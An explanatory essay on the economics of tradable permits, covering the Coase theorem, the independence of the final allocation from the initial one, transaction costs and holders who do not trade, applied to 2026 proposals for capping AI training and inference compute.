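# Efficiency of tradable permits: first allocation, resale, and a cap on AI training compute

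## Permits, caps and the proposals to apply them to AI training

A tradable permit is a transferable right to carry out one unit of an activity that a government has capped. The best-known permits cover carbon dioxide emissions. A government decides how many tonnes companies may emit in a year, issues permits for that many tonnes, and lets the companies buy and sell them. Economists call this cap-and-trade, and its appeal is that the government only has to set the total. It does not need to know which factories can cut emissions cheaply, because their owners will find it profitable to cut and sell the spare permits.

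During 2026 several writers proposed a cap, with tradable permits, on the computing that developers use to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. No government has such a cap in force, so the evidence on permit markets comes from pollution, radio spectrum and other fields, and applies to AI only by analogy. Any government that issues permits must choose who gets them first. A standard result in economics holds that this choice doesn't affect efficiency as long as holders can resell their permits. It is much less clear whether that would be true in a market with a handful of very large buyers.

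### From the cap to the penalty

A permit system starts with the cap, the total number of permits for a period, usually a year. Suppose a regulator wants to limit AI developers to a combined 10^28 FLOP of training in a year. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. If each permit covers 10^25 FLOP, the regulator issues 1,000 permits. It can auction them or give them away, either in proportion to each company's past use (grandfathering) or in proportion to each company's output times a standard rate of use per unit of output (benchmarking). The resulting distribution of permits is called the initial allocation.

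Holders then resell permits in what economists call the secondary market. A developer that holds 60 permits and plans a run of 10^27 FLOP, which requires 100, will look to buy 40 more from other holders. Carbon permits mostly trade on central exchanges. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the European Energy Exchange and the Korea Exchange as examples. Many systems also allow banking, which means keeping an unused permit for a later period.

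At the end of the year each developer reports its training compute, an auditor checks the figure, and the developer surrenders one permit for every 10^25 FLOP. The regulator cancels those permits. A developer that used 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP but holds only 100 permits is five short and pays a penalty for each. The penalty has to be well above the price of a permit, because audits will miss some violations. If the fine for a missing permit is $10 million and a permit sells for $15 million, developers will pay the fines and exceed the cap.

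These proposals depend on measurement. Christoph argues in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that compute is easier to regulate than what a model can do, because cloud providers already track each chip's use by the hour. That is true of the amount of compute, but its purpose is harder to track, because a record of chip-hours does not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

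Christoph also gives a short history of the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits, the price crashed, and they later tightened the cap. Emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, but he does not separate the effect of the permits from other causes, such as cheaper renewable power, so the figure is weak evidence for what trading achieved. The early price crash is more instructive for a compute cap, because if the cap exceeds what users would have used anyway, permits are worth almost nothing under any trading rules.

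Cap-and-trade is also easy to confuse with a credit programme, in which the regulator sets a baseline for each company and awards credits to those that stay below it. Bornstein and Bedi point out that a credit programme does not cap the total, since every new company can earn its own credits.

### Private and social efficiency

An allocation is privately efficient when the permits' total value to their users is as high as the cap allows. In an invented example, two developers are subject to a cap of three permits. Developer A would gain $900 million from a first permit, $500 million from a second and $200 million from a third. Developer B would gain $700 million from a first and $300 million from a second. These amounts are marginal values, meaning what one more permit is worth to a given user. The privately efficient allocation gives A two permits and B one, for a total of $2.1 billion.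 If A held all three, the total would be only $1.6 billion, and both developers would be better off if B bought the third permit at any price between $200 million and $700 million.

Social efficiency is the same test, but also counts the benefits and harms to everyone else. Suppose A would use its second permit to train a model that does $400 million of damage to outsiders, while B's models do none. A would still outbid B for that permit, $500 million to $300 million, even though society would gain only $100 million from A's use of it and $300 million from B's. Trading gives permits to the users who will pay the most, so it is socially efficient only if users rank in the same order by private and social value, or if another rule includes the outside harm in the price.

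### Training compute, and what a cap on it could limit

Training compute is the number of FLOP that computers perform while a model learns from data. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the largest training runs were approaching 10^27 FLOP, or 100 permits of the size used above. A trained model needs more computing to answer its users, which is called inference. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day at some 8 × 10^14 FLOP each, assuming a model with half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). That is a little over 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year. A company's yearly inference may therefore use about as much compute as one of its largest training runs, though a different assumption about the model would change the estimate considerably.

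In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero Forero puts the final training run at about 10% of the compute developers use for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs, the production of artificial training data and other work. He warns that the figure comes mainly from one estimate for one laboratory in one year. If it is roughly right, a cap that counted only final runs would exclude about 90% of research and development compute, and developers would have a strong incentive to shift work from final runs to activities the cap did not count.

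"Compute cap" can mean different things. One is a yearly limit on training FLOP that all developers share. If there are 1,000 permits and one developer uses 400, the others have 600 left, and that scarcity gives a permit its price. Each permit can be used only once.

A government could instead limit the number of chips that factories produce or that operators have running. Each permit would then cover a chip, which lasts for years and can switch between training models and serving customers. A cap on chips therefore does not fix the amount of training. Developers who devote a fifth of their chips to training could double that share without acquiring more permits. Faster chips would also allow more training under the same cap, unless the regulator counted in a unit such as the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Owners can rent out chips by the hour, so the cloud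 computing market would partly serve the purpose of a secondary market in permits.

A cap on AI training compute can also mean a ceiling on any single run, such as 10^27 FLOP. Any number of developers may train up to this ceiling at the same time, so a developer that stops at half of it leaves no unused allowance for others to buy. If a government let one developer sell its unused headroom to another, it would allow the oversized run that the ceiling was meant to prevent.

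Current law does less than any of these proposals. Bornstein and Bedi note that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) used FLOP counts to monitor risk. Developers who exceed the threshold take on additional duties, but there is no limit on how much anyone can train.

### The proposals

Plan A, set out in *AI 2040*, has the widest scope of these proposals. *AI 2040* comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of an AI catastrophe. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others (listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum) published the new scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, the world temporarily stops new training runs, and training then resumes under a regime in which frontier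 companies publish their algorithms.

The permits come later, when AI and robots have begun to transform the economy and governments want to slow the change. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes an auction of permits for scarce automation capacity. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, call the system "compute cap-and-trade". The permits cover machines, not training runs, which fits Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where Plan A is described as primarily a regulation of AI chips.

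Accounts differ on how fast the cap lets robot and compute production grow. In the scenario's text, the participating countries limit total production to fourfold growth a year, while Rodriguez and Cox give one doubling a year. Over three years, production would multiply by 64 under the first limit and by 8 under the second. The fourfold figure is better supported. Rodriguez and Cox most likely applied the economy's growth rate to the cap by mistake, since their summary also describes the economy as roughly doubling every year, with growth of about 85% by 2032–33.

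By 2032, in the scenario, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. Under the plan quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, most of the permit fees go to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend, which starts at $45,000 per person that year. The figures are fictional, but they illustrate how much money the initial allocation can distribute, even if it doesn't affect efficiency. At $200,000 each, permits for all 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion. An auction would bring that money to the public, whereas free permits would leave it with the companies that received them.

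Because each country has its own cap, the initial allocation of permits is a question between governments before it is one between companies. Plan A offers little guidance on allocation between governments. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make compute visible and how to destroy it if the agreement fails, but sets no procedure for governments to decide what compute may be used for. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and thought it best to let countries deal with cases as they came up. That may be good diplomacy, but it leaves open who could change a national cap, which a buyer would want to know before paying for a permit meant to last.

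Christoph's February 2026 proposal comes closest to a cap on training itself. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs count as high-stakes, then limit their total compute in each period. Developers would obtain tradable permits in units of compute, and would need more or fewer of them depending on an independent risk assessment. Auctions would raise money for audits and safety work in countries that lack them, while random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules. Christoph concedes that developers might split their work into pieces below the threshold, and that the monitoring could turn into government surveillance. The short article gives no figure for the cap.

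Bornstein and Bedi propose capping only inference, and only for companies above some level of use, because they fear that a cap on training would be harsh and would damage research. Their main aims are to cut energy use and to help smaller companies, which could sell permits they did not need. Each permit would cover an amount of electrical power. The government would issue permits free, by benchmarking, so that companies do not move abroad to escape the cost, and holders could bank unused permits.

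A small model supports the proposal. A company chooses how many FLOP to use in a year, x. More compute lowers its model's errors, which equal x^(−k), where k is a positive constant. Each FLOP costs a to run. Without permits, the company maximises −x^(−k) − ax, and the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If it receives free permits for F FLOP and can buy or sell permits at b per FLOP, each FLOP it uses takes a permit it could have sold. The cost of a FLOP therefore rises from a to a + b, and the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, use drops from 10 units to about 7.1. This choice does not depend on F, so a company with permits for 10 units sells about 2.9 of them, and a company with permits for 5 buys about 2.1.

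That looks like the standard result, but it follows easily because the model takes the permit price, b, as given. Under a real cap, the price moves until purchases match sales, but these equations don't require them to match. If every company received permits for 10 units, all of them would want to sell and none to buy. The model is closer to a tax of b on each FLOP combined with a gift worth b times F. It also treats every company as a price taker, a trader too small to move the price, which is a strange assumption for an industry that Bornstein and Bedi themselves call an oligopoly.

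Calero Forero favors caps without trading, mainly because he thinks the harm from a unit of compute depends on who uses it. He is unsure that slowing AI down is or ever will be desirable, but asks how a government should do it if the need arises. He would set a hard cap on the compute each company may use for research and development in a year, with a progressive tax on use just below the cap. A ceiling on each training run would stop a company from using its whole compute allowance on one very large model. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely. He would address unemployment separately, by taxing the deployment of the most capable systems.

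His yearly cap applies to each company separately, so the industry's total grows with the number of companies, much as in a credit programme. A government could turn these limits into tradable permits by fixing their sum and allowing transfers. Otherwise, a company with unused room under its cap cannot transfer it to one that would pay for it, however much both would gain.

The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all G20 nations endorsed the Carolina Principles on 2 September. These non-binding guidelines favour separate rules for each sector and discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. A compute cap needs a body to issue permits, audit users and collect fines. An existing agency could do this, but a single industry-wide cap would fit poorly with a sector-by-sector approach.

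### Resale rules and market power

Three of the four proposals include trading, but their authors have written very little about how it would work. Neither Buteau nor Rodriguez and Cox report any resale terms for Plan A or any limit on how many permits one company may own. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, but his remedy is slower progress and open research, which would let other companies catch up. Neither measure would stop a rich company from buying most of the permits at an auction.

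Bornstein and Bedi allow permits to be bought, sold and banked but do not say who may hold them or how many each holder may have. They suggest that a government could reduce the free allocation of a company guilty of "monopolistic actions", but do not define the phrase. Calero Forero considers the related problem that a company might split itself into several to collect several caps, and proposes that regulators count related entities together. Any limit on permit holdings would need the same rule.

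Christoph gives the concentration of frontier AI in a few firms as a reason to act, but does not consider how those firms would behave as buyers of permits. He expects trade to bring scarce compute to its "highest-value uses", but does not argue why it would do so in a market where a few developers might each need a hundred permits at once.

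## Why resale should make the first allocation irrelevant

Under certain conditions, holders trade permits until they reach an efficient final allocation, which is the same whoever held the permits first. Economists call this standard result on resale the independence property.

### From straying cattle to pollution licences

The argument comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), in which Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. Crops sell for $1 a ton, and adding a third steer to the herd would destroy three more tons. If the rancher is legally liable for the damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, and Coase counts giving up that payment as a cost of the third steer too. A steer that earns $5 after the rancher's other expenses joins the herd under either law,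 and one that earns $2 joins it under neither. The law therefore affects who pays whom, but not the size of the herd.

That is true only if bargaining costs nothing. Coase called this "a very unrealistic assumption" in the same article, so the article is the origin of both the standard result and one of the main objections to it. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than the bargain is worth, they don't bargain, and the law's first assignment of rights affects how much the economy produces.

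Later economists turned the argument into the "Coase theorem", which has many versions. Medema (2020), a historian of economics, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that if people are rational and transactions are free, they will reach an efficient outcome from any starting point. The second is that they will reach the same efficient outcome every time, which also requires, roughly, that what people would pay for a right does not depend on their wealth and that nobody's bid is limited by a lack of funds. Companies that care only about profit come close to meeting the first condition. A start-up that cannot borrow fails the second, because it may be unable to buy a permit that it would have kept if the government had given it one.

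Coase also suggested treating the right to do something harmful as a factor of production that companies can buy and sell, like land or machinery. Thomas Crocker in 1966 and John Dales in 1968 each proposed a cap-and-trade system for pollution. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, find the independence property implicit in both proposals, since owners of a well-defined right have an incentive to make any trade that benefits both sides.

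Montgomery (1972) gave the formal proof in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. He started from a problem that Kenneth Arrow had raised. In principle, one can create a separate market for the harm that each polluter does to each victim, but each market would have only one buyer and one seller, who need not behave competitively. A common permit avoids this because all the polluters trade the same thing. A compute market with a handful of large developers would be somewhere between Arrow's two-party markets and the market with many traders that the proof assumes.

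Montgomery analysed two kinds of licence, and Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, explain why the initial allocation was fully irrelevant for only one of them. Under his "pollution licences", a factory needs rights to raise the concentration of a pollutant at each location its smoke reaches. Montgomery proved that competitive trading of these licences meets the air-quality targets at the lowest total cost from any initial allocation. His "emission licences" cover the smoke itself, and he allowed a transfer only if it made the air no worse at any location. If the initial allocation left some location cleaner than its target, this rule could block trades that would have saved money without breaching any target, so the final outcome depended on the initial allocation. Krupnick and colleagues replaced the rule with a looser one, that pollution at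 each location must not exceed its target, which made the initial allocation irrelevant for emission licences too.

These complications disappear for pollutants that mix evenly in the air, because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from and permits can trade one for one in a single market. Krupnick and colleagues give the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. A simple cap on training compute would also allow one-for-one trade in a single market, since 10^25 FLOP in one data centre would count towards the total as much as 10^25 FLOP in another, whether or not the two do equal harm.

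Hahn and Stavins gave the independence property its name in 2010. Under their definition, the market meets the cap at the lowest total cost, and the final allocation of permits does not depend on the initial one. For a factory, the value of one more permit is the clean-up cost it avoids, so minimising total clean-up costs is the same as maximising the permits' value to their users. The definition therefore concerns private efficiency. It takes the cap as given, so a market can satisfy the definition even if the cap is badly chosen.

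### What a free permit costs its owner

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of what someone gives up by making it. If a permit sells for $40 million, a developer that uses one it received free gives up $40 million it could have had by selling, just as the rancher gives up the farmer's $3. A developer that had to buy the permit pays the same amount. Both should use a permit only if it is worth at least $40 million to them. A large free allocation makes a company richer, but gives it no more reason than anyone else to use permits on a training run of little value.

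To see this in symbols, suppose a developer receives e permits free and uses q of them, and that V(q) is the total value of using q permits. It can buy or sell at a price p that it is too small to influence. Its profit is

V(q) − p(q − e) = V(q) − pq + pe.

The free permits appear only in the last term, pe, which is a fixed sum whatever the developer does. The developer maximises profit by using permits until the marginal value of one more has fallen to p. If it used fewer, it would gain by using or buying more, and if it used more, it would gain by selling some.

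Bornstein and Bedi's model of inference permits leaves out how the price is set. The market price is the one at which the total number of permits developers want to use equals the cap. The number each developer wants to use at a given price doesn't depend on who received the free permits, so the market price doesn't either. If marginal values fall steadily as developers use more, there is only one such price and one final allocation.

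The final allocation is also efficient, meaning that no other division of the same number of permits would produce more total value. At price p, each developer chooses the number of permits that gives it the most value after subtracting their price, so it does at least as well as it would with its share under any other division. Adding across developers, total value minus the total price of the permits is therefore at least as high under trading as under the alternative. Both divisions use the whole cap, so the total price is the same in each, and total value is also at least as high under trading.

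### Three developers and 120 permits

In an invented example, developers A, B and C share a cap of 120 permits, or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. After using q permits, A values the next one at 100 − q, B at 80 − q and C at 60 − q, all in millions of dollars. At a price of p, they want 100 − p, 80 − p and 60 − p permits, or 240 − 3p altogether. This total equals the cap when p is 40, so A uses 60 permits, B uses 40 and C uses 20.

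A's marginal value falls from $100 million to $40 million over its 60 permits. The average is $70 million, so the permits are worth $4,200 million to A. The same calculation gives $2,400 million for B and $1,000 million for C, for a total of $7,600 million.

Suppose instead that the government gives each developer 40 permits and forbids trade. The total value of the permits is then only $7,200 million, because A would gain $60 million from another permit while C gets $20 million from its last one. If the government then allows resale, C sells A 20 permits, at which point both value the next one at $40 million. B already has the 40 permits it wants at that price, so it doesn't trade. A pays C $800 million for permits that are worth $1,000 million to A and were worth $600 million to C. Each ends up $200 million better off, and together their gains recover the missing $400 million.

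The table compares this with two other starting points. In one, A receives most of the permits free, as it might under grandfathering. In the other, the government sells all 120 permits at auction. The last four columns show what each party ends up with in millions of dollars, counting the value of the permits it uses plus what it earns from selling permits, minus what it pays for them.

| Initial allocation | Sales at $40 million each | A | B | C | Government |
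|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 each | C sells 20 to A | 3,400 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 0 |
| A 90, B 20, C 10 | A sells 20 to B and 10 to C | 5,400 | 1,600 | 600 | 0 |
| None, all auctioned | Government sells 60 to A, 40 to B, 20 to C | 1,800 | 800 | 200 | 4,800 |

Every row adds up to 7,600, and in every row A uses 60 permits, B uses 40 and C uses 20. The developers still have reason to fight over the first allocation. A is $3.6 billion better off under grandfathering than under the auction, so it could sensibly spend a great deal on lobbying for grandfathering, even though it would train the same models in both cases.

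In the auction, each developer states how many permits it would buy at each price, and the government finds the price at which the requests add up to 120. At $50 million the developers ask for only 90, and at $30 million they ask for 150. At $40 million they ask for exactly 120, so everyone pays that price. They don't need to trade afterwards, because each developer already has the permits it would have ended up with after resale. Hahn and Stavins compare only different ways of giving permits away, but Krupnick and colleagues, restating Montgomery, find that competitive bidding and free issue followed by trade both lead to the lowest-cost outcome. Leaving aside what the government does with the money, the difference is who gets the $4.8 billion the permits are worth.

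A tax of $40 million on every 10^25 FLOP would also lead A, B and C to use 60, 40 and 20 units. Taxes are the older remedy, and *Efficiency without Optimality* describes how economists worked out the case for uniform taxes alongside the case for tradable permits. Under both policies, each developer compares its own marginal cost or value with one common price. But to limit training to 120 units with a tax, a government would have to know the developers' values. If it set the tax at $30 million, they would use 150 units. With permits, it only has to issue 120, and trading sets the price.

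### Buying political support with permits

Legislators like the property because they can use permits to win votes. Stavins argues that in most legislation, the deals needed to build a majority make a policy less effective or more expensive. With tradable permits, a government can set the cap first and then let the legislature divide the permits among industries and regions. If the property holds, that division affects who gains and who loses, but not total pollution or the total cost of reducing it. Hahn and Stavins reviewed eight permit systems and judged that four strongly supported the property, though much of their assessment was descriptive, not statistical.

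Their main example of such a deal comes from the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. To reduce acid rain, Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and created tradable permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. Ohio's plants emitted more sulphur dioxide than any other state's and relied heavily on high-sulphur coal. According to Hahn and Stavins, extra permits for Ohio won the key support of John Glenn, one of the state's senators.

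The law's text, in Justia's *2014 US Code*, provides 200,000 extra permits a year from 1995 to 1999 for listed plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, put Ohio's share at 96,920 a year, on top of about 863,000 under the ordinary rules. At the expected price of $200 a ton, Ohio's bonus was worth about $19 million a year. A separate clause, in GovInfo's text of the law, adds 50,000 permits a year from 2000 for plants in ten states, including Ohio.

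The bonus's connection to Glenn is less clear. Hahn and Stavins place it in the Senate debate, but Joskow and Schmalensee report that it was added late, when negotiators from both chambers were merging their bills, in response to Midwestern demands that other regions share the cost. They also note that members from Indiana and Illinois held senior positions on important House subcommittees, and that two Ohio members sat on the one responsible for acid rain. The bonus may still have helped keep Glenn's support for the final bill, but it is uncertain whether it was included to secure his vote.

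A more serious problem with the example is that the 200,000 permits were added to the planned total, so Congress loosened the cap by about 3.6% to grant the favour. The independence property applies to different ways of sharing a fixed number of permits, so it doesn't justify issuing more. In the three-developer example, suppose the government gives C a bonus of 12 permits. If it takes them from A and B, final use stays at 60, 40 and 20. If it creates them, the cap rises to 132, the price falls to $36 million, and all three developers train more, each using four more permits.

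The rules for 2000 onwards illustrate this better. Legislators wrote about 30 special provisions, including one for North Dakota's power plants that Joskow and Schmalensee attribute to the state's senator Quentin Burdick, who chaired the Senate's environment committee. But the law also contained what they call a "ratchet", which scaled almost all the allocations down to fit a fixed total. In the Environmental Protection Agency's calculations for 2000–2009, the ratchet cut the yearly total from about 10.1 million permits to 9.1 million. Giving one state extra permits therefore mostly reduced other states' allocations rather than raising the cap. A legislature sharing out permits for AI training would need to adopt a similar rule before the bargaining began.

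### The premises

The derivation depends on six premises, and a compute cap could fail any of them.

1. Trading is cheap, and holders seek profit. With 40 permits each, A values another permit at $60 million and C values its last one at $20 million. If transferring a permit cost more than the $40 million difference, no trade would take place. Nor would it if C kept its permits out of habit, or if A could not raise the money to buy them.

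2. Traders find the gains from trade even though each knows only its own values. A public market price makes this easy. Without one, A doesn't know that C would accept $20 million and C doesn't know that A would pay $60 million, so each may hold out for a better deal and the sale may fall through.

3. Permits do not depend on what the holder does later. If this year's training earns a developer free permits next year, using a permit costs it less than the market price, and the free allocation is no longer a fixed sum. Hahn and Stavins describe permits based on recent output as a subsidy to production. Bornstein and Bedi's benchmarking would work this way if the regulator kept updating the output figures.

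4. Every trader is a price taker. If the government gave all 120 permits to C, the derivation would have C sell 60 to A and 40 to B at $40 million each. But C would be the only seller, and could make more money by selling fewer permits at a higher price.

5. Permits are useful in small amounts. Suppose instead that each developer needed exactly 50 permits for one training run worth $3 billion, and had no use for any other number. Below $60 million a permit they would ask for 150, and above it for none. At exactly $60 million they would not care whether they bought, but they would still buy in blocks of 50. No price sells exactly 120 permits. The efficiency argument would still work if there were a market price, but with demand like this there may not be one.

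6. Private value tracks social value. If it does not, 60, 40 and 20 may be the wrong allocation for society, and the government cannot correct it by changing who gets the permits first, because the developers will trade back to it.

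## Trading costs and holders who do not trade

In the three-developer example, C's sale of 20 permits to A cost nothing to arrange. Stavins (1995), in *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits*, concluded that when trades are costly, the initial allocation may matter, depending on whether the cost of trading one more permit stays constant, rises or falls as a trade gets larger.

### A constant cost per permit

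Suppose a buyer has to spend $10 million on each permit it acquires, on top of the price. If the developers start with 40 permits each, A buys 15 from C instead of 20. A then has 55 permits and values the next one at $45 million, while C has 25 and values its last one at $35 million. The $10 million gap equals the cost of a trade, so they would gain nothing from trading another permit, and they stop. B values a permit at $40 million. It won't buy at a total cost of $45 million or sell at a price of $35 million, so it keeps its 40.

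The permits are now worth $7,575 million to their users, $25 million less than in the efficient allocation. A also pays $150 million in trading costs. The developers together gain $225 million, compared with the $400 million they would have gained if trading cost nothing.

If the government instead gives A 35 permits, B 40 and C 45, A buys 20 and the final holdings are again 55, 40 and 25. A buyer that starts with e permits and faces a trading cost of t per permit makes a profit of V(q) − (p + t)(q − e), so it buys until its marginal value falls to p + t. A seller doesn't pay the trading cost, so it sells until its marginal value rises to p. In both cases the final holding doesn't depend on e, just as when trading was free. But a holder whose marginal value starts between p and p + t doesn't trade, and uses exactly what the government gave it.

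From a start of 60, 40 and 20, all three developers are in that position, so nobody trades and nothing is lost. The final allocation therefore depends on the initial one, but only over a certain range. When B starts with 40 permits, A ends with 55 if it starts with fewer than 55, ends with 65 if it starts with more than 65, and otherwise keeps what it has. Small changes in the initial allocation make no difference as long as A remains a buyer and C a seller, unless a change stops a holder from trading, in which case it affects the other developers too. For example, if A starts with 40, B with 42 and C with 38, B keeps its 42, and A and C end with 54 and 24.

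Hahn and Stavins say that independence holds in the constant-cost case. Baudry, Faure and Quemin (2020), in *Emissions trading with transaction costs*, find that the initial allocation can matter even then, because companies in their model also decide whether to trade at all. The example fits both accounts, since independence holds only for companies that keep trading. Baudry and colleagues also include a fixed cost, such as an exchange's membership fee, which keeps more holders from trading. If A starts with 58 permits and C with 22, moving two more permits to A would gain only $4 million, so a $5 million legal bill would prevent the trade.

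### Rising and falling costs

The table shows how many permits A ends up with under different trading costs. The rising cost starts at $10 million and grows by $0.5 million with each permit A buys. The falling cost starts at $25 million and drops by $0.75 million with each permit.

| Cost of trading one more permit | A's final permits, from 40, 40 and 40 | A's final permits, from 35, 40 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
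| None | 60 | 60 |
| Constant | 55 | 55 |
| Rising | 52 | 51 |
| Falling | 52 | 55 |

When the cost of trading rises with each additional permit, a less efficient first allocation leads to a less efficient final one. A has more permits to buy, and it stops buying when the next one costs too much to trade. Stavins considered this case unlikely, because A could split its order into many small purchases, each costing about $10 million a permit to arrange, and still end with 55 permits. Liski (2001), whom Hahn and Stavins cite, objected that splitting an order only works if it costs nothing to approach a new seller. With three developers, A has hardly any new sellers to approach.

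The cost of trading each additional permit may instead fall if brokers discount large orders. A worse initial allocation then leads to a better final one. If A starts with five fewer permits, it ends with three more, because its larger purchase makes the last permits cheaper to trade. The improvement is worth $39 million, but A spends $104 million more on trading, so this isn't a reason to choose a worse initial allocation.

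Cason and Gangadharan (2003), in *Transactions Costs in Tradable Permit Markets*, used laboratory markets to test how trading costs interact with the initial allocation of permits. When each additional permit cost less to trade, prices stayed closer to the efficient level if the initial allocation was further from the efficient one. The same happens in the example, where the efficient price is $40 million and C sells at $32 million from the equal start and $35 million from the worse one. The experiment supports Stavins's reasoning, but it can't establish which pattern of trading costs a real market would have.

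Trading costs can also fall as the market gets busier, because brokers compete for business and everyone can see recent prices. Hahn and Stavins report Liski's finding that, in that case, independence holds only if the initial allocation is far from the efficient one. A bad allocation leads to many trades, which makes trading cheap enough to correct it. A nearly efficient allocation gives holders few reasons to trade, so the market stays thin and the remaining errors persist. If a regulator gave each AI developer roughly the permits it planned to use, there might be no working market when a developer's plans changed.

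Montero (1998) added uncertainty about whether a sale will go through after the traders have paid to arrange it. If the chance of approval depends on the size of the trade and the effort spent on it, a less efficient first allocation tends to lead to a less efficient final one, even when trading costs fall with the size of the trade. A compute regulator that reviewed each sale on safety grounds could create this uncertainty.

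### How much trading has cost

*Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control*, a magazine article by Stavins in *Resources*, contrasts two American cases. On the Fox River in Wisconsin, where companies could trade water pollution permits, administrative requirements wiped out nearly all the gains from trade. The market for lead in petrol did much better. The government required little paperwork, and the refineries already did business with each other. Even so, Hahn and Stavins cite Kerr and Maré (1998), who found that 20% of 87 refineries did not trade in 1983 or 1984. Some credits turned out to be invalid after refineries had sold them, so buyers had to check each seller's reputation. Kerr and Maré estimated that such costs made the programme 10–20% less cost-effective.

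Southern California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, has capped nitrogen oxide emissions from factories and power plants around Los Angeles since 1994. Fowlie and Perloff (2008) report in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* that its brokers at first charged $150 per trade plus 3.5% of the value, and that participants later put total broker fees at 1–3%. Baudry and colleagues cite a much higher estimate for the US sulphur dioxide market, where Toyama (2019) put trading costs at 15–35% of the permit price.

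The $10 million charge in the example is a quarter of the permit price, so it is near the top of this range. At 5% of the price, or $2 million, A would buy 19 permits instead of 20, and the misallocation would cost $1 million. The loss shrinks much faster than the trading cost because a smaller charge prevents fewer trades, and the trades it does prevent are the least valuable ones.

Baudry and colleagues estimated the trading costs that best explained which companies in the European carbon market bought, sold or stayed out between 2008 and 2012. Their estimate was about €10,000 a year for each company that trades, plus €1 per permit. One large exchange charges €2,500 a year and about €3 per 1,000 permits, or about 0.3 cents each, so its fees explain very little of the €1. The rest could be brokers' charges, staff time or reluctance to trade, and Baudry and colleagues accept that their figures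 combine all such obstacles.

### Holders who keep what they receive

Reluctance to sell can have the same effect as a trading cost. People tend to value something more highly because they already own it, which psychologists and economists call the endowment effect. Suppose three developers start with 40 permits each, and each demands $10 million more for a permit than the permit is worth to it. They end up with 55, 40 and 25, just as they would with a $10 million trading cost, although nobody has spent anything on trading. An economist who sees only the final holdings can't tell whether reluctance or a trading cost limited the trade.

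Hahn and Stavins acknowledge that a bias found in individual consumers may not affect companies. Baudry and colleagues think it does, citing a laboratory experiment by Murphy and Stranlund (2007) and interviews by Venmans (2016). But a company that might easily overlook a few surplus carbon permits worth tens of euros each is less likely to overlook an unused permit worth $40 million.

Many companies also treat permits simply as a legal requirement to meet, which need not involve any bias. Some of the plant managers Venmans interviewed saw the carbon market as an ordinary regulation that limited their emissions, and left the permits to the accounting department. In the early years of the US sulphur dioxide market, some electricity companies kept their total emissions within their free allocation and moved permits only among their own plants. Many had little reason to do otherwise because,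 as Hahn and Stavins explain, state regulators commonly required utilities to pass any gain from selling assets on to customers through lower prices.

In the European market, about a third of companies made no trades in a typical year between 2008 and 2012. A company that receives the right number of permits has no need to trade, and one with too many may be saving them for later, so this alone doesn't prove there is a problem. But about 80% of these companies had more permits than they needed and kept all of the surplus. By the end of 2012, their saved permits averaged 140% of that year's allocation, and they could have sold some of them. Baudry and colleagues also cite Naegele (2018), who found companies with surplus permits more reluctant to trade than those that were short. Only companies that are short have to act to comply with the rules.

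Other companies want to trade but lack the money. In the original example, A starts with 40 permits and needs $800 million to buy 20 more. If it could raise only $432 million, the price would settle at $36 million, A would buy 12 permits and B would buy 4. A would then value another permit at $48 million and B at $36 million, but A couldn't afford to bid for it. If A had started with 60 permits, it would have kept them all. Hahn and Stavins add that permits are easy to turn into cash, so a large free allocation can help a company pay for other investments and affect whether it stays in business.

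### Field tests of independence

To test whether companies' emissions depend on their first allocation of permits, researchers need some companies to receive more permits for a reason unrelated to their emissions. Simply comparing permits with emissions isn't a sound test, because governments usually give more permits to companies that pollute more, so the two rise together even in a perfect market.

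RECLAIM's designers worried that prices would swing if every plant settled its account on the same date, so they randomly assigned plants to one of two yearly cycles. This also made allocations differ by chance, because each plant's allocation shrank every year, in January for the first group and in July for the second. From January to June, a plant in the second group had about 13% more permits than it would have had in the first. When Fowlie and Perloff compared permits and emissions directly, plants with 10% more permits had 4–5% more emissions. When they used only the differences created by the random assignment, they found no statistically significant effect of permits on emissions.

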